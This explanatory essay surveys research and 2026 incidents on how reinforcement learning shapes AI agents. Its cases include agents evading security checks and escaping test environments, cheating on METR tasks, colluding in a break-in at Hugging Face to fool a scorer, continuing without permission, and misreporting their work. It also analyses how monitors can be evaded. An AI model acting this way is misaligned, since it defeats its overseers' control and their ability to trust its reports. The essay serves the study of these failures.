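In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model on a single narrow task, the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and rewarded it with its own payoff. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the model learned to defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Against a cooperative opponent that never retaliates, ten rounds of defection earn 50 points and ten rounds of cooperation earn 30.

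Jiao and colleagues then gave the trained model three tests that had not been part of its training. These were the Dictator Game, in which a player divides a sum of money with someone who has no say, a standard measure of how much weight people give to others' gains, and a questionnaire about narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish than it had been before training, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the change. However, the researchers had chosen a training game and an opponent that rewarded selfishness. The experiment therefore shows that selfishness rewarded in one narrow setting can spread to others, but not that reinforcement learning in general makes models selfish.

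The training method can also affect whether agents become more or less aggressive. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning among several agents consistently failed to produce cooperation in games of this kind. Agents trained with a method that takes the other player's learning into account adopted tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. This strategy earns a good payoff and is not easy to exploit.

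Researchers disagree about how far bad behavior learned through reinforcement learning spreads. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* reports that models consistently learned to exploit loopholes in five environments, and it describes these exploits as generalizable skills. A similar study at ICML 2026 found only limited transfer. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

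The same post contrasts this with work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on insecure code. Some of those models then asserted that humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice. So a policy can acquire a bad character without being rewarded for results, which fits the persona selection model.

Good habits may also spread. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved alignment broadly. It also reports that its models' scores on such traits rose substantially from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking that August and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. These are different products, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from restraint training. OpenAI also tested its own models, and a model that tracks what graders reward might score well for that reason alone.

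### InstrumentalEval and the effect of a few sentences

In February 2025, He et al. introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark to compare models trained on outcomes with models trained on human preferences. Such comparisons between finished products are hard to interpret because the products seldom differ only in their reinforcement learning.

The benchmark has 76 scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, self-replication, escaping monitoring and deception. A model writes one response to each scenario, and another language model judges whether the response proposes or endorses such a strategy. The benchmark measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with real access, such as a bank login. It also relies on the judge to distinguish a plan to avoid shutdown from a discussion of one.

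Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used it to test Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, with GPT-5.2 as judge. At each size there was a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. Hoscilowicz added one of two short passages to each prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other demanded transparency and forbade deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. These are the shares of responses that the judge counted as power-seeking or similar:

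| Model | With the encouraging passage | With the restraining passage |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, instruction-trained | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, instruction-trained | 82% | 3% |
| 30B, thinking | 73% | 4% |

The added passage had by far the largest effect. The high rates in the middle column mostly reflect obedience, since the passage was close to an instruction to behave that way. Hoscilowicz compared the two passages only with each other, not with an unaltered prompt, so the results don't show how these models behave by default.

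Size made little difference. With the restraining passage, the larger trained models did slightly better, but each model was scored on 71 responses. The small instruction-trained model gave three bad responses and the large one two, while the small thinking model gave seven and the large one three. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into gaps of a few percentage points. The thinking models, whose training is probably closest to outcome-based training, did slightly worse than the instruction-trained ones with the restraining passage. With the encouraging passage, the small thinking model did worse than its instruction-trained counterpart and the large one did better.

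Post-training made the models easier to steer in both directions. Base models still gave bad responses about a quarter of the time when told not to, probably because they follow instructions less reliably. Post-trained models rarely did, but they went further than the base models when encouraged. Part of their restraint came from refusals, with the 30B post-trained models refusing about a fifth of the scenarios on safety grounds when given the restraining passage.

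Hoscilowicz concludes that greater capability doesn't have to mean weaker control, but notes that steerability also helps malicious users. These users can also remove the restraint from models that anyone can download by training them further. The owner of a shop agent that runs on such a model can make it modest or ruthless by asking.

### Systematic errors and random errors

A more capable agent could also become more erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They used a standard way of splitting up error:

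error = bias² + variance

Suppose the shop's owner wants a monthly profit of exactly 11,000 euros. One agent earns 13,000 every month by overcharging. Measured in thousands of euros, it misses by 2 each time, so its average squared error is 4, all of it bias. A second agent earns 9,000 in half the months and 13,000 in the other half. Its average squared error is also 4, but this is all variance because its average profit is 11,000.

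Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 when all the error is systematic to 1 when all of it is random. A maximizer with a wrong goal should score near 0, because it would miss in the same direction each time. If more capable models made mostly random errors, that would be evidence against the expectation that they become coherent maximizers of unintended goals.

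The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each task. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as self-preservation. In every setting, errors were more random where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within a single question, attempts that ran longer than the model's median were also more inconsistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

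The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining mistakes became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become more random on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

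Hägele and colleagues infer that failures on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. The main objection in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong writer RobertM, is that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. A model whose tiny remaining error is 99.9% variance could still competently pursue a goal its owner opposes. RobertM also argues that incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it rose slightly with size only in the hardest of five groups of questions.

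Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of its three comparisons, the bowl experiment and a survey. In the survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. This seems weak evidence, because respondents may see a large company with many aims as incoherent even if it dominates its market. Sohl-Dickstein described the overall relationship between incoherence and model size as complex, and the relationship between incoherence and task length as extremely robust. He conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. Another of the researchers agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured.

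*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* also questions the result on length, on the grounds that a long argument can make more answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. A commenter on RobertM's post added that randomness can be skillful, since the best strategy in many competitive games is to vary one's moves unpredictably. A satisficer that took the first acceptable plan it found would also vary from month to month, so inconsistency doesn't show whether an agent is confused or satisficing.

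*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between losing track of something read early on, failing to look up something needed, and having badly calibrated values. The post predicts that losing track explains most of the growth with length, which developers could test. Suppose the owner forbids hidden fees on the first day and the agent adds one in the sixth week. If it drops the fee when someone repeats the rule just before the decision, it had lost track of the rule rather than worked around it. The post proposes this test but reports no results from it.

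A simple calculation also suggests caution about extrapolating to very long tasks. Suppose an agent's mistakes shift the shop's profit by 10 euros a day at random, up or down, and also by 1 euro a day in the same wrong direction. After n days, the variance is 100n and the squared bias is n². Random error makes up 91% of the total squared error after 10 days and 9% after 1,000, so a steady error that is hard to notice in short tasks can dominate long ones. Hägele and colleagues saw the opposite trend, but a steady error can't accumulate in a multiple-choice answer as it can over a year of running a business.

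Averaging the answers from many attempts has a similar effect. In a test with o4-mini, averaging reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. A company that averages 32 attempts would remove most of the random error, so the remaining error would be more systematic.

Hägele and colleagues themselves state the most important limit for the Goodhart argument. Their tasks had correct answers, so the training objective hardly differed from what the developers intended. Where the two do differ, they worry that this difference would make up most of the error as models improve, because the other kinds of error shrink toward zero. Their result is therefore some evidence against models accidentally developing stable goals of their own, but it gives no reassurance about an agent that developers reward for profit when the owner wants something more.

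### Direction, size and confidence

There is fairly good evidence that more outcome-based reinforcement learning shifts behavior toward whatever earns reward. The effect was large in the o3 run, where the late checkpoint was more aggressive but also more honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded. More training should increase aggression where harmful methods raise the reward and the grader misses them. We can be moderately confident of this for coding tasks and simple games, but much less confident for a job like running a shop, which none of these experiments covered.

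Experiments with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 give no sign that a bigger network is more aggressive when its training stays the same. The differences between sizes were small, noisy or dependent on difficulty. The models had at most about 32 billion parameters, so these results don't exclude an effect in much larger models, and Byrnes's forecast concerns systems far beyond any of these.

Restraint training seems to make agents less aggressive, and instructions can have an even larger effect, at least on what small models write. It is least certain how well restraint survives further reinforcement learning. The vending tests and OpenAI's trait scores cover newer and more capable models, but both compare finished models, so the same scores could come from a weak push toward aggression or from a strong one that restraint training has so far offset. The next model could behave differently depending on which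 is true, especially if its developer adds reinforcement learning faster than restraint training. Developers are best placed to find out, because they can save a checkpoint before restraint training and have it run the same shop as the finished model.

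## Training agents to persist until a task is done

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more persistent as a side effect, but developers also train for persistence deliberately. OpenAI calls it "model laziness" when an agent stops halfway and leaves the user to finish the job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability are abilities that underlie success at long tasks, and tests models on simple generated puzzles aimed at each. Scores on an adaptability puzzle correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, though this may partly be because better models tend to do better at most tasks.

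The shop's agent could stop at 11,000 euros because it had reached the target, or at 10,400 because a supplier didn't answer. Developers mainly want to prevent the second kind of stop. An agent that never gives up before reaching its target can still be a satisficer, because satisficers in Simon's sense can be very persistent.

### How developers remove early stopping

The simplest method is to reward the agent only for finishing the task. Suppose roadworks close the shop's street for a month, and no plan the owner would permit can reach 11,000 euros. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the target is out of reach. On each attempt, it has a 1% chance of reaching the target through a plan the owner would forbid, such as charging regular customers for pans they never ordered.

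Giving up always earns 0, so another attempt is always worth more. The agent has a 26% chance of reaching the target in 30 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Discounting doesn't give it a reason to quit, because it shrinks the reward for a late success but never pushes it below zero. With a penalty of 0.02 per attempt, the stopping rule for costly search would tell the agent to quit, since one more attempt would lose 0.01 on average.

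Training on such months also makes the policy more likely to choose forbidden plans, because every attempt that earns reward uses one. In an ordinary month, when permitted plans work half the time, only about 2% of the successes would come from forbidden plans.

Training selects more strongly for persistence when tasks are longer. If a task has 20 obstacles and an agent has a 10% chance of giving up at each one, it finishes 12% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up at each obstacle finishes 82% of the time, so it collects almost seven times as much reward.

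Developers and users can also get persistence without further training. They can tell the agent to continue until every check passes and not to come back with questions, in which case it persists because it is following instructions. Or they can put the agent inside an outer loop, a program that restarts it with the same instruction until the job is done. The system as a whole then persists, even though the agent may give up as quickly as before. In the month of the roadworks, a loop without a limit would keep restarting the agent until it charged the customers.

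### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that the link between long tasks and stubbornness is nearly a tautology. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he was answering people who took comfort in how little language models seemed to want. His argument runs:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
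2. An agent that wanders off toward a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach the original one.
3. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks keeps returning to some target, whatever gets in its way.
4. Such an agent "wants" the target in a behaviorist sense, which describes how it acts and implies nothing about feelings.
5. The target need not be the one its developers trained it on or the one its user requested.
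6. When people try to shut the agent down, they are one more obstacle.

On this account, the models of 2023 were mild for the same reason they failed at long projects, so developers who fixed the failure would also remove the mildness. Soares says he offers even less argument for the fifth step than for the others. He relies on the same comparison with evolution that Turner uses.

The first four steps are convincing, but they don't imply maximizing. An agent that gets past every obstacle to reach 11,000 euros wants that target in Soares's sense, even if it then stops. The sixth step assumes that the agent's target leaves out the owner's authority. If the target is "11,000 euros, as long as the owner wants this to continue", a request to stop isn't an obstacle.

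Byrnes made a similar point in a review of the post. He agreed that an agent can't pursue long-term goals without something like wanting, but listed three ways to avoid disaster. The agent could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goal when the two conflict. Developers could shape what the agent wants so that turning on people doesn't look attractive to it in new situations. Or they could decline to build such agents and keep people involved in the work.

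Some commenters objected that the goal could be held outside the model. A program can direct a language model the way a manager with long-term aims directs an employee who thinks only about today's work. The outer loop is such a program, and its owner can read and edit it, which is an advantage over a goal encoded in a network's weights. But a loop that checks only for 11,000 euros doesn't limit how the agent gets there.

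### What happened in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the change that Soares expected. When earlier models ran into the limits of their test environment, they "would simply stop and return to the user". A new internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so its persistence was also valuable.

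In one case, researchers had the model work on a public benchmark for training small language models and told it to post its results only internally, on Slack. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked outside access, a step where earlier models had given up. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model evaded it, stating openly to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to do so. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

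For METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, similar behavior became a measurement problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies that the task disallows. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

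| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which implies that the model cheated in every run METR had for them. A reward for completing the task would score the model as in the last row whenever the checker missed the cheating. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

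That July, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a much more serious incident. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent internal research model.

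The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing answers mattered less because they had already found a way to generate them. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. The shop faced the same conditions during its month of roadworks, but here hundreds of agents worked together on the forbidden plan.

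Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the internal model and paused the training of new models for two weeks. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run that it had also paused. But on September 20, another research model in training, which OpenAI had meant to work offline, got onto the internet and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

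In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Digital Trends. The model had become less "lazy", but it more often continued without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its own actions less accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

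OpenAI has disclosed more of these incidents than most companies, but they also occur with other developers' models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### What the remedies cost

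OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the long-running model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. This seems to involve little tradeoff with performance, since an agent that remembers the owner's ban on hidden fees probably remembers the sales figures better too.

Developers can also grade agents on whether they stay within their permitted scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does this better than GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes that ranged from its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. But in simulated hacking scenarios run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute counted completed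 attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. It also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have detected that the scenarios were simulated. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on OpenAI's scores alone.

The shop's reward shows why grading for scope can make agents lazy again. Suppose the agent gets 1 for reaching the target and r for stopping with an honest report. A monitor catches forbidden plans 20% of the time, and the agent then gets a penalty of c instead of the reward. A forbidden plan is worth 0.8 − 0.2c on average.

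- With c = 1, the forbidden plan is worth 0.6, so r has to exceed 0.6 before the agent prefers to stop. But the agent will then also quit whenever its best permitted plan has less than a 60% chance.
- With c = 5, the forbidden plan is worth −0.2. An r of 0.1 is enough, and the agent quits only when its best permitted plan has less than a 10% chance.

A large penalty looks much less attractive when the monitor makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of permitted attempts, a permitted plan with a success rate of p is worth 0.95p − 0.25, and the agent quits whenever p is below about 37%. The trade-off Jain describes therefore depends on the monitor's accuracy, and a more accurate monitor would let developers get more of both persistence and restraint.

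OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents reviews the whole run, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. It can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity. In one of these, the agent found some hung processes and tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

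Because of this monitoring, users' agents now stop more often. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no figures for them or for the work they delayed. The losses that outsiders can see are the weeks without training and the canceled launch.

Limits on an agent's budget are easy to impose. In the shop, cutting the budget from 300 attempts to 30 lowers the chance of a forbidden success from 95% to 26%. But if the only permitted solution to a hard problem also turns up once in 100 attempts, the cut lowers the chance of finding it by just as much. Budgets can also affect how agents treat one another when they communicate. In the Hugging Face incident, coordinating agents sought out others that had little budget left, and so less to lose, and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own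 tasks.

Developers can also limit what persistent agents may do from the start. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that are always on and keep looking for ways to help. Users give them goals and define what they may do on their own, and a separate check runs before they act. A shop agent could look for cheaper suppliers all year but would have to ask before borrowing money. Soares's critics have this design in mind, although it depends on the owner setting the right permissions and on the check catching anything the owner missed.

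After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning that rewards correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. METR had warned in June that if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might have only learned to evade detection.

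### Maximizing, misunderstanding or obeying

Obedience to a demand to finish fits the benchmark case best. The model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results and followed the one that required more work. It should have prioritized its user, but it pursued a goal from instructions it had read. Obedience fits the Hugging Face incident badly, because the agents had clear instructions to use only one method and a warning that any other would fail. Obedience may partly explain why the attack spread, since developers had trained these agents to collaborate with others in some cases, and the agents may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

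Training the model to remember its instructions helped on long tasks, so poor understanding of limits explains some of the failures. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face realized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. The AI Security Institute likewise found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope, then went ahead because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. These agents understood the limits well enough, but the limits had too little influence on what they did.

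Some of the agents' reasoning resembles maximizing. One considered a riskier way of tampering with the scoring, estimated that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and dropped the idea. A bounded-utility maximizer that wanted only to pass would make the same calculation, which leaves out whether tampering is allowed. Yet other agents gave up their own chances of success in order to help the group. An agent maximizing its own score would do this only if it had almost no chance left. At least one agent reasoned that it was in this position, while others described their help as altruistic.

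A persistent satisficer could have done most of the same things. An agent with an impossible task never reaches its threshold, so its behavior can't show whether it would stop there. Ling and colleagues' wage-setting agents were in a similar position when no legal wage could meet their target. METR's results are somewhat more informative because its tasks had legitimate solutions, though the long ones may have been beyond the model's ability. None of these cases offered an easy gain after the agent had already succeeded, like the extra 300 euros.

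The incidents are therefore much better evidence about the means that persistent agents will use than about how much they aim to achieve. They are strong evidence against the idea that human-like habits keep a capable agent from extreme plans, at least when ordinary plans fail. It is still unclear how much of this behavior came from persistence training, because Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how it arose in training. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to checkpoints and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
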